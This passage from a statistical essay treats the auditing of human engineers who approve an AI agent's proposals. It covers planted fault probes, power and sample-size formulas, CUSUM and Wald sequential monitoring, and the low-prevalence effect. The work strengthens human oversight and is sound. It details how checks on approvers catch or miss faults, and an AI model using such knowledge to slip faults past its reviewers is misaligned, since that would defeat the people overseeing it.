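The smallest decline of interest is the smallest one that the organisation would act on. Hickey and colleagues say that a statistician cannot choose it, because it depends on what the difference means in practice. In the invented team, the agent produces about eight faults a week by itself. Engineers with an H of 80% let through about 1.6 of them, and those with an H of 60% let through about 3.2. *Sample size estimation for power and accuracy in the experimental comparison* (2018) advises researchers to fix the smallest relevant difference before the experiment. Otherwise, a very large audit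 could show a statistically significant fall from 80% to 79%, even though nobody would act on it.

### A fall from a known baseline

The simplest case is an engineer whose earlier hit rate, H₀, is known exactly. To keep the risk of a false alarm at 5% with n new probes, the auditor sets an alarm line 1.645 standard deviations below H₀:

alarm line = H₀ − 1.645 × √(H₀(1 − H₀) / n)

If the hit rate has fallen to H₁, 80% of scores should be below that line, so the line also has to be 0.842 standard deviations above H₁:

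alarm line = H₁ + 0.842 × √(H₁(1 − H₁) / n)

Setting the two expressions equal and solving for n gives the formula used earlier for clean controls, with H in place of F:

n = [(1.645 × √(H₀(1 − H₀)) + 0.842 × √(H₁(1 − H₁))) / (H₀ − H₁)]²

*The POWER Procedure*, part of the manual for the statistics program SAS, lists the same formula. For the invented fall from 80% to 60%, n is [(1.645 × 0.400 + 0.842 × 0.490) / 0.20]² = 28.7, or 29 probes. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes 69 probes. At two probes a week each, one engineer needs more than 14 weeks to see 29 probes, and the team of eight needs less than two weeks.

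The formula approximates the number of misses with a normal curve, but the actual number is always whole. With 29 probes, the exact binomial test signals a decline at 10 or more misses. An engineer with an H of 80% has a 4.9% chance of missing that many, and an engineer with an H of 60% has a 78.5% chance, so the true power is slightly below 80%.

Adding one more probe lowers the power of this test to 71%. Ten misses out of 30 would occur 6.1% of the time without any decline, so the auditor needs 11 misses to conclude that vigilance has declined. Power reaches 80.5% with 35 probes and stays above 80% from 38 onwards. The same sawtooth pattern appears in a SAS example about late flights, where 119 flights give a power of 80% but 122 give only 76%. For a fall from 90% to 80%, 69 probes give an exact power of 75%, and the auditor needs 78 to reach 80%.

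When the required number of probes is not feasible, Hickey and colleagues suggest calculating the power of the largest possible sample. In a 13-week quarter, one engineer in the invented team receives 26 probes, which gives the exact test a power of 64%. A quarterly test of individuals would therefore miss more than a third of falls from 80% to 60%. The auditor should also allow for probes that yield no usable answer. If 10% are lost, the auditor needs 39 probes to get 35 usable results.

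The 5% risk applies to one test after the planned number of probes. An auditor who checks after every probe and stops at the first alarm will raise more false alarms, unless the plan accounts for early looks. *A phase II study of capecitabine and oxaliplatin combination chemotherapy* describes a trial with one planned early look, after 13 of 43 patients. The trial was designed to distinguish a 40% response rate from a 20% one.

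### When the baseline is an estimate

An auditor rarely knows the earlier H exactly, and treating an estimate from a short pilot as exact can be unfair to the approver. An engineer whose true H is 70% has a 24% chance of catching at least 16 of 20 pilot probes. If the auditor then records a baseline of 80% and uses the 29-probe test, that engineer has a 36% chance of setting off the alarm even if their vigilance hasn't declined.

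A fair comparison allows for chance in both periods. If H has not changed, both scores come from one common rate, which the auditor estimates by the average of the two, H̄. With equal numbers of probes, the number needed in each period is:

n = [1.645 × √(2H̄(1 − H̄)) + 0.842 × √(H₀(1 − H₀) + H₁(1 − H₁))]² / (H₀ − H₁)²

For a fall from 80% to 60%, H̄ is 70% and n is 64, so the audit needs 128 probes across the two periods. That is more than four times as many as with a known baseline. Fisher's exact test, a stricter method for comparing small samples, needs about 74 probes in each period.

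The table gives the number of probes needed to detect several declines, using the normal formulas. The weeks are based on the invented rate of two probes per engineer per week. The last row shows the proportional loss for an approver who starts at 50%, which may be more realistic than 80%.

| Fall in H | Probes, known baseline | Weeks, one engineer | Weeks, team of eight | Probes in each of two periods | Weeks per period, one engineer | Weeks per period, team of eight |
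|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | 29 | 14.5 | 1.8 | 64 | 32 | 4 |
| 80% to 70% | 109 | 54.5 | 6.8 | 231 | 115.5 | 14.4 |
| 90% to 80% | 69 | 34.5 | 4.3 | 157 | 78.5 | 9.8 |
| 50% to 37.5% | 97 | 48.5 | 6.1 | 194 | 97 | 12.1 |

Detecting a 10-point decline takes nearly four times as many probes as detecting a 20-point decline, because the number needed depends on the square of the difference. Studies in other fields need similarly large samples. *The impact of a multifaceted intervention to reduce potentially inappropriate prescribing*, a before-and-after study of older hospital patients, calculated that it needed 229 patients in each group to detect a change from 30% to 20%.

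A longer baseline reduces the number of probes needed later. With 123 probes in the first period, 41 in the second are enough to detect a fall from 80% to 60%. The total rises from 128 to 164, but the auditor gets an answer sooner after the decline begins.

### Testing d′ instead of H

If H falls from 80% to 60% and F stays at 5%, d′ falls by 0.59, from 2.49 to 1.90. With 29 probes and 100 clean controls in each period, the usual formula gives d′ a variance of 0.115 before the fall and 0.100 after it. The variances add, so the standard error of the difference is √0.215 = 0.46. An observed fall would have to exceed 1.645 × 0.46 = 0.76 to be significant, and the test would detect the true fall only about 35% of the time. A test on H with the same probes would detect it about 51% of the time.

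With 100 clean controls in each period, the d′ test cannot exceed 63% power, however many probes the auditor plants, because of the uncertainty in F. One way to reach 80% is to use 96 probes and 500 clean controls in each period, whereas the test on H needs 64 probes and no clean controls.

Testing d′ is worth the extra effort when approvers may also have become more or less ready to reject. After a serious incident, for example, engineers might start rejecting more proposals of every kind. If H stayed at 80% while F rose from 5% to 15%, d′ would fall from 2.49 to 1.88, but a test on H alone would not detect the decline.

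Comparisons between people need F for the same reason. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) reports that, among 333 airport screeners, the rate of alarms when the system had planted nothing ranged from 0% to 19%. For routine checks on the same approver, testing H and watching the ordinary rejection rate for a shift in threshold is usually the better use of effort.

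### One approver or the whole team

Pooling the team's results works badly if only one person declines. In the invented team, one engineer's fall from 80% to 60% lowers the average by only 2.5 points. The next table gives the number of probes needed to detect this drop in the average against a known baseline of 80%.

| Engineers who fall to 60% | Team average | Probes needed | Weeks at 16 a week |
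|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60% | 29 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 70% | 109 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 75% | 419 | 26 |
| 1 | 77.5% | about 1,630 | 102 |

Pooling the engineers' probes would take almost two years to detect one engineer's decline, while testing that engineer's probes alone would take less than four months. But if all eight engineers are tested separately with the exact 29-probe test, the chance of at least one false alarm is 33% when nobody's vigilance has changed. Dividing the 5% significance level by eight keeps that chance at or below 5%, but each engineer then needs about 50 probes, which take 25 weeks to collect.

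An organisation may want both tests. A change in the agent or its interface would probably affect everyone, so the pooled test should find it quickly. Fatigue or a heavier workload may affect only one person, and the pooled test could miss that.

### Clustering and the design effect

The two-period formula treats every probe as an independent result. Probes answered by the same approver are not fully independent, because some approvers are consistently better than others. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance in probe results that comes from differences between approvers. When each approver sees m probes, the required total grows by the design effect:

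design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 8 probes per approver and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.7, which raises the required number of probes in each period from 64 to about 109. For a team with an average H of 80%, a ρ of 0.1 means the approvers' true hit rates have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points.

The figure of 109 assumes that the auditor enlarges the sample by adding approvers, to about 14 with 8 probes each. Giving more probes to the same number of approvers raises m and therefore the design effect. With eight approvers per period, the audit would need 288 probes per period, or 36 per person. With six, no number of probes would be enough, because the differences between approvers would obscure the decline.

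This penalty applies when different people work in the two periods, for example before and after a contractor takes over the reviews. If the same eight engineers work in both, the auditor can compare each engineer with their own earlier score, which cancels the stable differences between engineers. The original 64 probes per period are then enough to detect an average fall of 20 points among those eight, provided each engineer sees the same number of probes in both periods. This result is harder to generalize to other approvers, because the size of the decline may differ from person to person.

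*Bloom* (2025), a study of a language-model system for changing people's habits, illustrates the advantage of such pairing. With 54 participants, it had 80% power to detect a change within people of 0.39 standard deviations, but a difference between two groups had to be 0.78 standard deviations for the same power.

Testing more people can also make up for fewer trials per person. *Power contours* (2019) reanalysed a vision experiment and found that 12 participants would have given 80% power if each had completed only about 30% of the trials. For a team-wide question, it therefore makes sense to spread the probes across all eight engineers rather than test two heavily.

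Airport data give some idea of the size of ρ. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted threat images shown to 728 screeners over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variance in people's scores that reflects true differences between them. About 100 images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, as long as the average hit rate was below 90%. Reliability grew with the number of images, m, as the standard Spearman–Brown formula predicts:

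reliability = mρ / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

A reliability of 0.7 with 100 images implies a ρ of about 0.023. At that value, the number of probes needed would rise only from 64 to about 74 if each approver received 8. Engineers may differ more than airport screeners, who must all pass the same certification, so a ρ of 0.1 seems a reasonable cautious assumption until an organisation has its own data.

The same figures are a reason not to rank approvers. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person. With a ρ of 0.023, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 probes per approver, and reaching 0.9 would take about 385. At two probes a week, one engineer in the invented team would need more than a year and a half for the former and about three years and eight months for the latter.

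### Keeping probe difficulty equal

A change in the mixture of probes can look like a decline in vigilance. If an engineer catches 95% of easy probes and 65% of hard ones, the hit rate H is 80% when half the probes are hard and 72.5% when three quarters are. Collecting more probes with the harder mixture would only make this false decline more statistically significant.

The auditor can prevent this bias by preparing all the probes in advance and assigning them at random to the two periods. Using equal numbers of easy and hard probes in each period is better still. Comparing easy probes with easy ones and hard with hard removes the variation between difficulty levels, which in this example reduces the number of probes needed by roughly 14%.

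Another method divides the probes into two sets, A and B, so that no engineer sees the same probe twice. Half the engineers see set A first and the other half see set B first, so each set contributes equally to both periods. This balances difficulty across the team, but a change in one engineer's results could still reflect a difference between the sets.

Giving everyone the same few probes saves work but creates another kind of clustering. If a fault is unusually obscure, all eight engineers may miss it, and the auditor has learned about only one fault. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, had this problem when testing AI code reviewers on eight files with planted defects, three times per file. One version found the defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14. A test that treated the runs as independent gave a p-value of 0.017. But repeated runs on the same file often agreed, and a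 test that treated each file as one unit gave 0.0625, which is not significant. Kwon concludes that a follow-up would need 12 to 25 files, and that more runs on the same eight would not help.

The difficulty of the probes also affects statistical power. Suppose d′ falls by 0.59 while the threshold stays the same. For probes that the engineer used to catch 80% of the time, the hit rate drops to 60%, and the auditor needs 29 of them to detect the fall. For probes with a 50% hit rate, the rate drops to 28%, and the auditor needs 30. For probes with a 99% hit rate, the rate drops only to 96%, and the auditor needs about 114. Glaring probes are still better for detecting approvals given without reading.

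Hofer and Schwaninger found a similar problem with easy probes when they compared individual screeners' scores on odd and even days. For 333 screeners, who caught nearly all the planted images, the correlation was only 0.33 after seven months. For another 74 screeners, who saw harder images, it was 0.70 after one month. Part of the improvement may have come from showing the second group each threat in a fixed position in a fixed bag, which kept its difficulty constant.

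### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model is a compromise between testing each approver alone and pooling everyone. It assumes that the approvers' true hit rates vary around a team average, and it pulls each person's score towards that average. In a simple version, the estimate for one approver is:

estimate = w × own hit rate + (1 − w) × team hit rate

The weight, w, equals the reliability in the Spearman–Brown formula, so a person's own score counts for more as the number of probes grows. Suppose an engineer in the invented team catches 17 of 29 probes, or 59%, while the team average is 80%. If ρ is 0.1, w is 0.76 and the estimate is 64%. If ρ is 0.023, w is 0.40 and the estimate is 71%.

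This adjustment usually makes the estimates more accurate across the team, because very low scores are often partly bad luck. It can also hide a real decline in one person by pulling their score towards those of seven colleagues who have not changed. The estimates depend heavily on the assumed ρ, and eight engineers provide little information about it. The auditor should therefore report the estimates for several plausible values of ρ, alongside each engineer's raw score.

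To measure a decline, the model needs a starting level and a change for each engineer, and it can include the difficulty of each probe. It estimates each engineer's level and change partly from the other engineers' results. *Bloom* treats its simple sample-size calculation as an upper limit, because repeated observations and partial pooling typically reduce the number of observations needed. An audit of eight people might still need the full number. The auditor can check by simulating thousands of audits with a known decline, fitting the model to each and counting how often it detects the decline. Hickey and colleagues recommend simulation for designs with several complications of this kind.

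### Showing that vigilance has held

A non-significant result does not show that H has stayed the same. Suppose an engineer catches 24 of 29 probes in one period and 19 of 29 in the next. The observed rate has fallen from 83% to 66%, but the one-sided p-value is about 0.07, so the fall is not significant. The 90% confidence interval for the change runs from an improvement of 1 point to a fall of 36 points, so the results are also consistent with a large decline in vigilance.

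A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest decline the organisation can tolerate. The test then assumes that H has fallen by at least that margin unless the approver's results provide enough evidence against it. With a known baseline of 80% and a margin of 10 points, the test starts by assuming that H is now 70% or lower.

If the engineer's true H is still 80%, 119 probes give the test a power of 80%. The engineer passes with 27 or fewer misses. The late-flight example from SAS uses the same arithmetic, with late flights in place of misses. One engineer in the hypothetical team would need about 60 weeks to see 119 probes, and the whole team would need seven and a half.

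A margin of 20 points needs only 33 probes, and the engineer passes with 8 or fewer misses. But passing shows only that H is above 60%, so this margin is suitable only if the organisation could accept an H just above 60%. If the baseline is an estimate, the test needs about 198 probes in each period for a margin of 10 points, or about 50 in each period for a margin of 20.

These numbers are sensitive to the engineer's true hit rate, H. With 119 probes and a margin of 10 points, power rises to 92% if H is 82% and falls to 62% if H is 78%, so an engineer who has declined by only 2 points would fail the test more than a third of the time. Failing does not prove a decline of 10 points, just as a non-significant result in the ordinary test does not prove that nothing has changed.

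The auditor should compare each period's results with the original baseline rather than with the previous period. Otherwise an engineer could pass every time while H fell by 5 points in each of four periods, from 80% to 60%.

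## How soon can continuous monitoring raise an alarm?

The fixed test of 29 probes gives an auditor no result for one engineer in the invented team for more than 14 weeks. Rerunning the test after every probe and acting on the first significant result can raise an alarm sooner, but each test is another chance to mistake a few unlucky misses for a decline. If H is still 80%, running the exact test at the 5% level after each of the 29 probes has a 13.6% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 4.9% for a single test at the end. If the auditor never stops testing, a false alarm is certain eventually.

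Medical researchers have the same problem when they check a trial before it ends. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, recount how McPherson explained it to doctors. Ten tests on accumulating data at the 5% level have a false-alarm risk of nearly 20%, and lowering the level to 1.07% per test restores the overall 5%. McPherson also wanted researchers to fix the number and timing of the tests in advance. That suits a trial, which has a planned end, but an audit of approvers may go on for years.

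For an open-ended audit, the usual measure of a monitoring rule is its run length, the expected number of probes before it raises an alarm. A good rule has a long run length while H is unchanged and a short one after H falls. Some methods instead limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that these methods often take longer to detect a real change.

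### Several misses in a row

The simplest rule raises an alarm after k misses in a row. Let q be the miss rate, 1 − H, and let E(k) be the run length. To see k misses in a row, the auditor must first see k − 1. The next probe then completes the run with probability q, and otherwise the count starts again:

E(k) = E(k − 1) + 1 + (1 − q) × E(k)

Solving this step by step from E(0) = 0 gives:

E(k) = (1 − q^k) / ((1 − q) × q^k)

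With k = 3, the run length is about 155 probes at a miss rate of 20% and 24 at 40%. At two probes a week, an engineer in the invented team whose miss rate stayed at 20% would set off a false alarm about every 78 weeks, and the auditor would detect a fall to an H of 60% after about 12 weeks. With k = 4, false alarms would come about every 780 probes, or seven and a half years, and detecting the fall would take about 63 probes, or 32 weeks.

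The eight engineers together see 16 probes a week. If the auditor keeps a separate count for each, someone will set off a false alarm about every 10 weeks with k = 3, or every 49 weeks with k = 4. If the auditor puts all the probes into one sequence and everyone falls to 60%, the alarm comes after about 1.5 weeks with k = 3 and 4 weeks with k = 4.

These are averages, and individual runs vary widely. With k = 3, an unchanged engineer has a 15% chance of a false alarm within the first quarter (26 probes), even though the average time to a false alarm is 155 probes. The rule also discards information, because each hit resets the count of misses. An engineer who repeatedly missed two probes and caught the next would have an H of 33% but never set off the alarm.

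### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test uses every result. After each probe, the auditor divides the probability of that result at an H of 60% by its probability at an H of 80%, and adds the natural logarithm of the ratio to a running total. A miss is twice as likely at 60% (40% against 20%), so it adds ln 2, or 0.693. A hit is less likely at 60%, so it adds ln(0.60/0.80), or −0.288.

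The auditor declares a decline when the total reaches an upper limit, declares no decline when it reaches a lower one, and otherwise shows another probe. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real decline, Wald's limits are:

upper limit = ln(0.80 / 0.05) = 2.77

lower limit = ln(0.20 / 0.95) = −1.56

Four misses at the start add up to 2.77 and trigger the alarm. Six hits at the start bring the total to −1.73 and end the test with a conclusion of no decline. *Simulation‐Based Comparison of Standard Versus Rotational Laryngeal Mask Airway Insertion Techniques* used the same acceptable and unacceptable failure rates, 20% and 40%, to chart when trainee anaesthetists had become proficient with an airway device.

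The expected number of probes is roughly the expected final total divided by the average change per probe. If H is still 80%, the total falls by 0.092 per probe on average and ends at about −1.34, so the test takes about 15 probes. If H is 60%, the total rises by 0.105 per probe on average and ends at about 1.91, so it takes about 18. Both are well below 29. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer probes on average at either value of H.

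The figures of 15 and 18 are slightly too low because the total usually goes a little past a limit. In *Some Improvements in Setting Limits for the Expected Number of Observations*, Wald derived closer bounds for cases like this one, where the average change per probe is near zero. Counting every possible sequence of hits and misses gives averages of about 16 and 21, with actual error rates of 4% and 18%.

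A single test can also run much longer than the average. About 15% of tests on an unchanged engineer, and 23% of those on an engineer whose H is 60%, are still undecided after 29 probes. Tests usually take longest when the true rate lies between the two rates being tested. In the University of York's *Characteristic Qualities of Sequential Tests of the Binomial Distribution*, a test of a 2% defect rate against 10% takes an average of 39 observations when the true rate is 2%, 47 when it is about 5% and 28 when it is 10%. For the invented engineer, the longest average is about 22 probes by Wald's approximation, which occurs when H is 71%.

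### Catching a change at an unknown date

Wald's test assumes that H stays at either 80% or 60% from the first probe to the last, but an engineer may work well for months and then decline. If the auditor ignored the lower limit and kept adding to the total, it would be −5.8 after 20 hits in a row. The engineer would then have to miss 13 probes in a row to reach the alarm.

E. S. Page solved this problem in 1954 with the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which never lets the total fall below zero:

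new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + weight of the latest result)

Old hits therefore can't accumulate to offset later misses. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes the Bernoulli CUSUM, the version for yes-or-no results, as a test of whether a hospital's failure rate has changed from some unknown patient onwards.

An auditor can keep a simple version by hand, adding 2 points for a miss and subtracting 1 for a hit. Wald's weights have a ratio of 2.4 to 1, so rounding to 2 to 1 makes little difference. The auditor can find the exact run length by treating each possible score as a state and solving for the expected number of further probes from each one. The table gives the results for the invented engineer, starting from a score of zero.

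| Rule | Probes to a false alarm, H = 80% | Probes to detection, H = 60% | Weeks to a false alarm | Weeks to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 misses in a row | 155 | 24 | 78 | 12 |
| 4 misses in a row | 780 | 63 | 390 | 32 |
| CUSUM, alarm at 7 points | 160 | 19 | 80 | 10 |
| CUSUM, alarm at 8 points | 254 | 23 | 127 | 12 |
| CUSUM, alarm at 10 points | 658 | 32 | 329 | 16 |
| CUSUM, alarm at 11 points | 1,051 | 36 | 526 | 18 |

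The CUSUM with an alarm at 11 points gives fewer false alarms than the four-miss rule and detects the decline in just over half the time. Repeating the fixed 29-probe test on each new block of probes would give a false alarm about every 590 probes, and would detect a decline that began at the start of a block after about 37 probes. The 10-point CUSUM is only slightly better on both measures.

Published comparisons favour the CUSUM more strongly. Reynolds and Stoumbos found that it detects changes substantially faster than the traditional p-chart, which groups items into samples and plots the proportion in each. *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* (Inadomi, Singh and colleagues, 2020) reports an average run length of 23.0 periods for a p-chart and 6.7 for a Bernoulli CUSUM. A shorter run length is an advantage only if the charts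 have the same false alarm rate.

In manufacturing, where defects are rare, run lengths are much longer. In *A Closer Look at the Equivalence of Bernoulli and Geometric CUSUM*, Saccucci, Lucas and colleagues calculated them for a chart designed to detect a rise in the defect rate from 1% to 2.5%. On average, the chart gives a false alarm once every 29,249 items, and signals after 527 items at a defect rate of 2.5% or 66 items at 10%. An auditor can't use this chart for approvers who normally miss one probe in five, because it would raise an alarm after about 30 probes even if their miss rate hadn't changed.

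Saccucci and colleagues also recommend a head start, in which the score begins halfway to the alarm threshold. On their chart, this cuts the time to detect a 2.5% defect rate from 527 items to 335, while the run length to a false alarm drops only from 29,249 to 27,880. A head start is useful after retraining, when the auditor wants to know quickly if it failed. With the 8-point CUSUM, starting at 4 points reduces the average time to detect an H of 60% from 23 probes to about 16, and the run length to a false alarm falls from 254 to 229.

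All these figures depend on the baseline. If the engineer's usual H is 75% rather than 80%, the 8-point CUSUM gives a false alarm about every 105 probes instead of every 254. An auditor with only a short pilot should therefore set a higher alarm level, or wait for a better baseline before starting the chart.

The weights can also allow for the difficulty of each probe. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, recommend a risk-adjusted CUSUM for monitoring surgeons, whose patients differ in their risk of a poor outcome. In the earlier example of weaker evidence, the engineer's hit rate fell from 99% to 92% on glaring probes and from 50% to 35% on subtle ones. Missing a glaring probe would add ln(8/1) = 2.08 to the score, three times as much as missing an ordinary probe, while missing a subtle one would add only 0.26.

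### Gradual decline and weighted averages

A CUSUM designed to detect a sudden fall is slow to respond to a gradual one. Suppose the invented engineer's H slides steadily from 80% to 60% over a year. If a miss adds 2 points and a hit subtracts 1, the score tends to rise only once H falls below 67%, in about week 35. A chance run of misses may raise an alarm earlier, but for most of the year the chart gives little warning.

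An exponentially weighted moving average tracks the level of H directly. It counts a hit as 1 and a miss as 0, and gives the latest result a fixed weight, λ:

new average = λ × latest result + (1 − λ) × old average

With λ = 0.1, the latest probe has a weight of 10%, the one before it 9%, the one before that 8.1%, and so on. During the steady slide, the average lags behind the true H by about nine probes, or 1.7 percentage points. The average is also noisy, with a standard deviation √(λ / (2 − λ)) times that of a single result, or about 9 points for an H of 80%. Reducing λ to 0.05 lowers the standard deviation to about 6 points but increases the lag to about 3.7 points.

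In the comparison by Inadomi and colleagues, the weighted average had the shortest run length, at 5.5 periods. Saccucci and colleagues argue that no procedure has been shown to beat a properly designed CUSUM when small changes matter. Designing for a slow decline means choosing weights for a smaller fall, such as from 80% to 70%, and accepting a longer wait.

The auditor can use both a weighted average to show the team where H seems to be heading and a CUSUM to signal when to act. Steiner and Woodall similarly advise hospitals that like a particular display of surgeons' results to keep it and run a CUSUM in the background to generate the alarms.

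### Confidence intervals that allow repeated looks

After an alarm, the auditor still needs an estimate of the current H, and the ordinary 95% interval is valid only for a single look at a time planned in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each probe, with a 95% chance that *all* of them include the true rate. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) developed methods for building such sequences without assuming a particular distribution, in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*. As *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains, an analyst can keep recalculating the interval and use the data to decide when to stop, without losing control of the error rate.

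One method for hits and misses resembles Wald's test. The auditor calculates the likelihood of the results at each possible value of H, then averages these likelihoods over all values from 0% to 100%. The auditor excludes a value once the average is at least 20 times the likelihood at that value. The true H has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever being excluded, however long the audit lasts.

The drawback of a confidence sequence is its wider interval. For 16 catches in 20 probes, it runs from 47% to 97%, compared with 58% to 92% for the Wilson interval. For 80 in 100, it runs from 65% to 91%, compared with 71% to 87%. If an engineer keeps catching 60% of probes, the Wilson interval excludes 80% after about 16 probes and the confidence sequence after about 45. A CUSUM designed to detect a fall from 80% to 60% is much faster, so confidence sequences are better for reporting H at irregular times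 than for raising the first alarm.

A confidence sequence that starts at the first probe also assumes that H stays the same. After a change, it mixes the old and new levels. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes a remedy, the backward confidence sequence, which can detect a change even when the auditor knows neither level.

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) offers another way to relax the assumptions, with CUSUM-style methods that guarantee a minimum run length to a false alarm without a complete probability model of the results. These methods could help if probes vary in difficulty in ways the auditor can't model. For a few similar probes a week, the ordinary CUSUM is easier to explain and probably good enough.

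### Monitoring eight approvers

Eight separate fixed tests have about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm, and the risk adds up in the same way under continuous monitoring. If the auditor runs a CUSUM for each of the eight engineers and sets the alarm at 8 points, the team can expect a false alarm about every 16 weeks. Raising the threshold to 11 points reduces this to about one every 66 weeks, but increases the average time to detect one engineer's fall to 60% from 12 weeks to 18.

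*Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026) uses separate charts of this kind to look for fraud in networks where people rate one another and each account has only a few ratings. A union rule raises an alarm as soon as any one chart does. The paper cites earlier work showing that the CUSUM keeps its optimality guarantees under this rule.

The auditor could add a pooled CUSUM chart to detect declines that affect the whole team. If all eight engineers fall to 60%, a pooled chart with an alarm at 11 points signals after about 2.3 weeks. This ninth chart would raise a false alarm about every 66 weeks, so all nine together would raise one about every 33 weeks.

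### What to do after an alarm

Because false alarms are unavoidable, an alarm should lead to more probes before anyone judges the engineer. *The SPRT chart for monitoring a proportion* describes a similar approach for production processes, in which each check is a small sequential test, so the number of items inspected depends on what the inspector has just found.

The US federal regulation *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty* (eCFR) requires people who screen cervical smears for cancer to take a 10-slide test every year. Anyone who scores below 90% must take another 10-slide test within 45 days. After a second failure, the laboratory must provide training and have someone re-examine the screener's new slides until the screener passes a 20-slide test. The screener has to stop working only after a third failure, and must then complete at least 35 hours of further education and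 pass another 20-slide test before returning.

A short retest protects competent screeners from failing by chance, but it is a poor safeguard for patients because it also gives weaker screeners another chance to pass. If every slide counts equally, a screener who is right 95% of the time has a 9% chance of failing the first test, but less than a 1% chance of failing the first two. A screener who is right only 80% of the time has a 61% chance of passing at least one of the two tests.

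After an alarm on the 8-point CUSUM, the auditor could begin a stronger second stage, giving that engineer five new probes a week and applying Wald's test to the new results alone. The old results can't count again because the auditor singled out this engineer for those bad results. Wald's test fits this stage better than the first, since any decline has presumably already begun.

If the engineer has not changed, the second stage takes about 16 probes, or three weeks, and wrongly confirms a decline 4% of the time. Across the invented team, that reduces false findings against a person from one every 16 weeks to about one every seven and a half years. If H has fallen to 60%, the second stage takes about four weeks and confirms the decline 82% of the time. The whole process then averages about 16 weeks, slightly less than the single-stage CUSUM takes with an alarm at 11 points.

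If the second stage does not confirm an engineer's decline, the engineer returns to ordinary monitoring, preferably with a head start of 4 points. While the second stage is running, a colleague could review the engineer's riskier fixes, since the alarm may be genuine. The best alarm level depends partly on how much the organisation values earlier detection, but the auditor can set it lower with a second stage, because a false alarm then leads to about 16 extra probes and doesn't harm anyone's reputation.

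## Do approvers treat planted faults as they treat real ones?

An auditor measures H on probes to estimate what share of the agent's own faults an approver catches. That share can differ from H even if the approver never recognises a probe as a test. Planting probes makes faults more common, which may change how readily the approver rejects. The planted faults may also be easier to see than the agent's own, or of a different kind.

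### How rarity changes the hit rate

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one. When only 1% of displays did, they missed 30% and decided much faster that no tool was there. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists driving hazards, mammograms and skin lesions among the searches in which researchers have since found the same effect.

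In 2007 Wolfe's group used simulated X-ray images of luggage and cut the share of bags containing a weapon from 50% to 2%. Misses rose, false alarms fell and d′ barely changed, so people were mostly demanding more evidence before they reported a weapon. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern across 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The threshold for reporting a target was much higher when targets were rare, with an average effect of 1.80 standard deviations, but sensitivity showed no reliable change. The true shift in threshold is probably smaller, because the less precise studies tended to report the largest shifts, a common sign of publication bias.

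The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Approvers seldom get such feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe a road-hazard task in which people without feedback did not become stricter. They also describe sorting tasks in which people began to count more things as targets once targets were rare. An approver who never hears about missed faults may therefore shift less than most laboratory volunteers.

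The best field evidence comes from breast cancer screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones into the routine work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were plainly visible.

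The setting changed as well as the rarity, because in the laboratory the radiologists knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that people would try harder with what seem to be real patients, so the setting alone should have improved performance in the clinic. That is plausible, but clinical work probably has more interruptions than a laboratory session.

Not every experiment has found that people miss rare targets more often. Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, had ten radiologists search lung scans for three kinds of lesion. The radiologists missed 4.3% of the harmless kind, which appeared in 40% of scans, but only 1.5% of the cancers, which appeared in 2%. The task was easy, the radiologists knew which lesions were serious, and half of all scans contained a lesion, so the experiment tested rare types of lesion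 rather than rare targets overall. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that many misses were hasty responses that people could correct if given the chance. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, note that the chance to correct responses did not help in harder searches.

All these studies used images, and nobody seems to have properly tested the effect on people who approve an agent's proposals. The closest comparison, between Yan's groups with different shares of excessive requests, shows no sign of the effect.

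### What an ideal approver would do

Some shift is reasonable. The same suspicious detail is more likely to mean a real fault when faults are common, so an approver who wants to keep the total harm from errors low should reject more readily. The best threshold is the point where the likelihood ratio, β, equals:

best β = (1 − fault rate) / fault rate × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Because β = exp(d′ × c), the best c is ln(β) / d′. The costs cancel when an auditor compares two fault rates. In the invented team, two probes per 100 proposals raise the fault rate from 1% to 3%, so taking the probes away should raise the threshold by:

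ln[(0.99 / 0.01) / (0.97 / 0.03)] / 2.49 = ln(3.06) / 2.49 = 0.45 standard deviations

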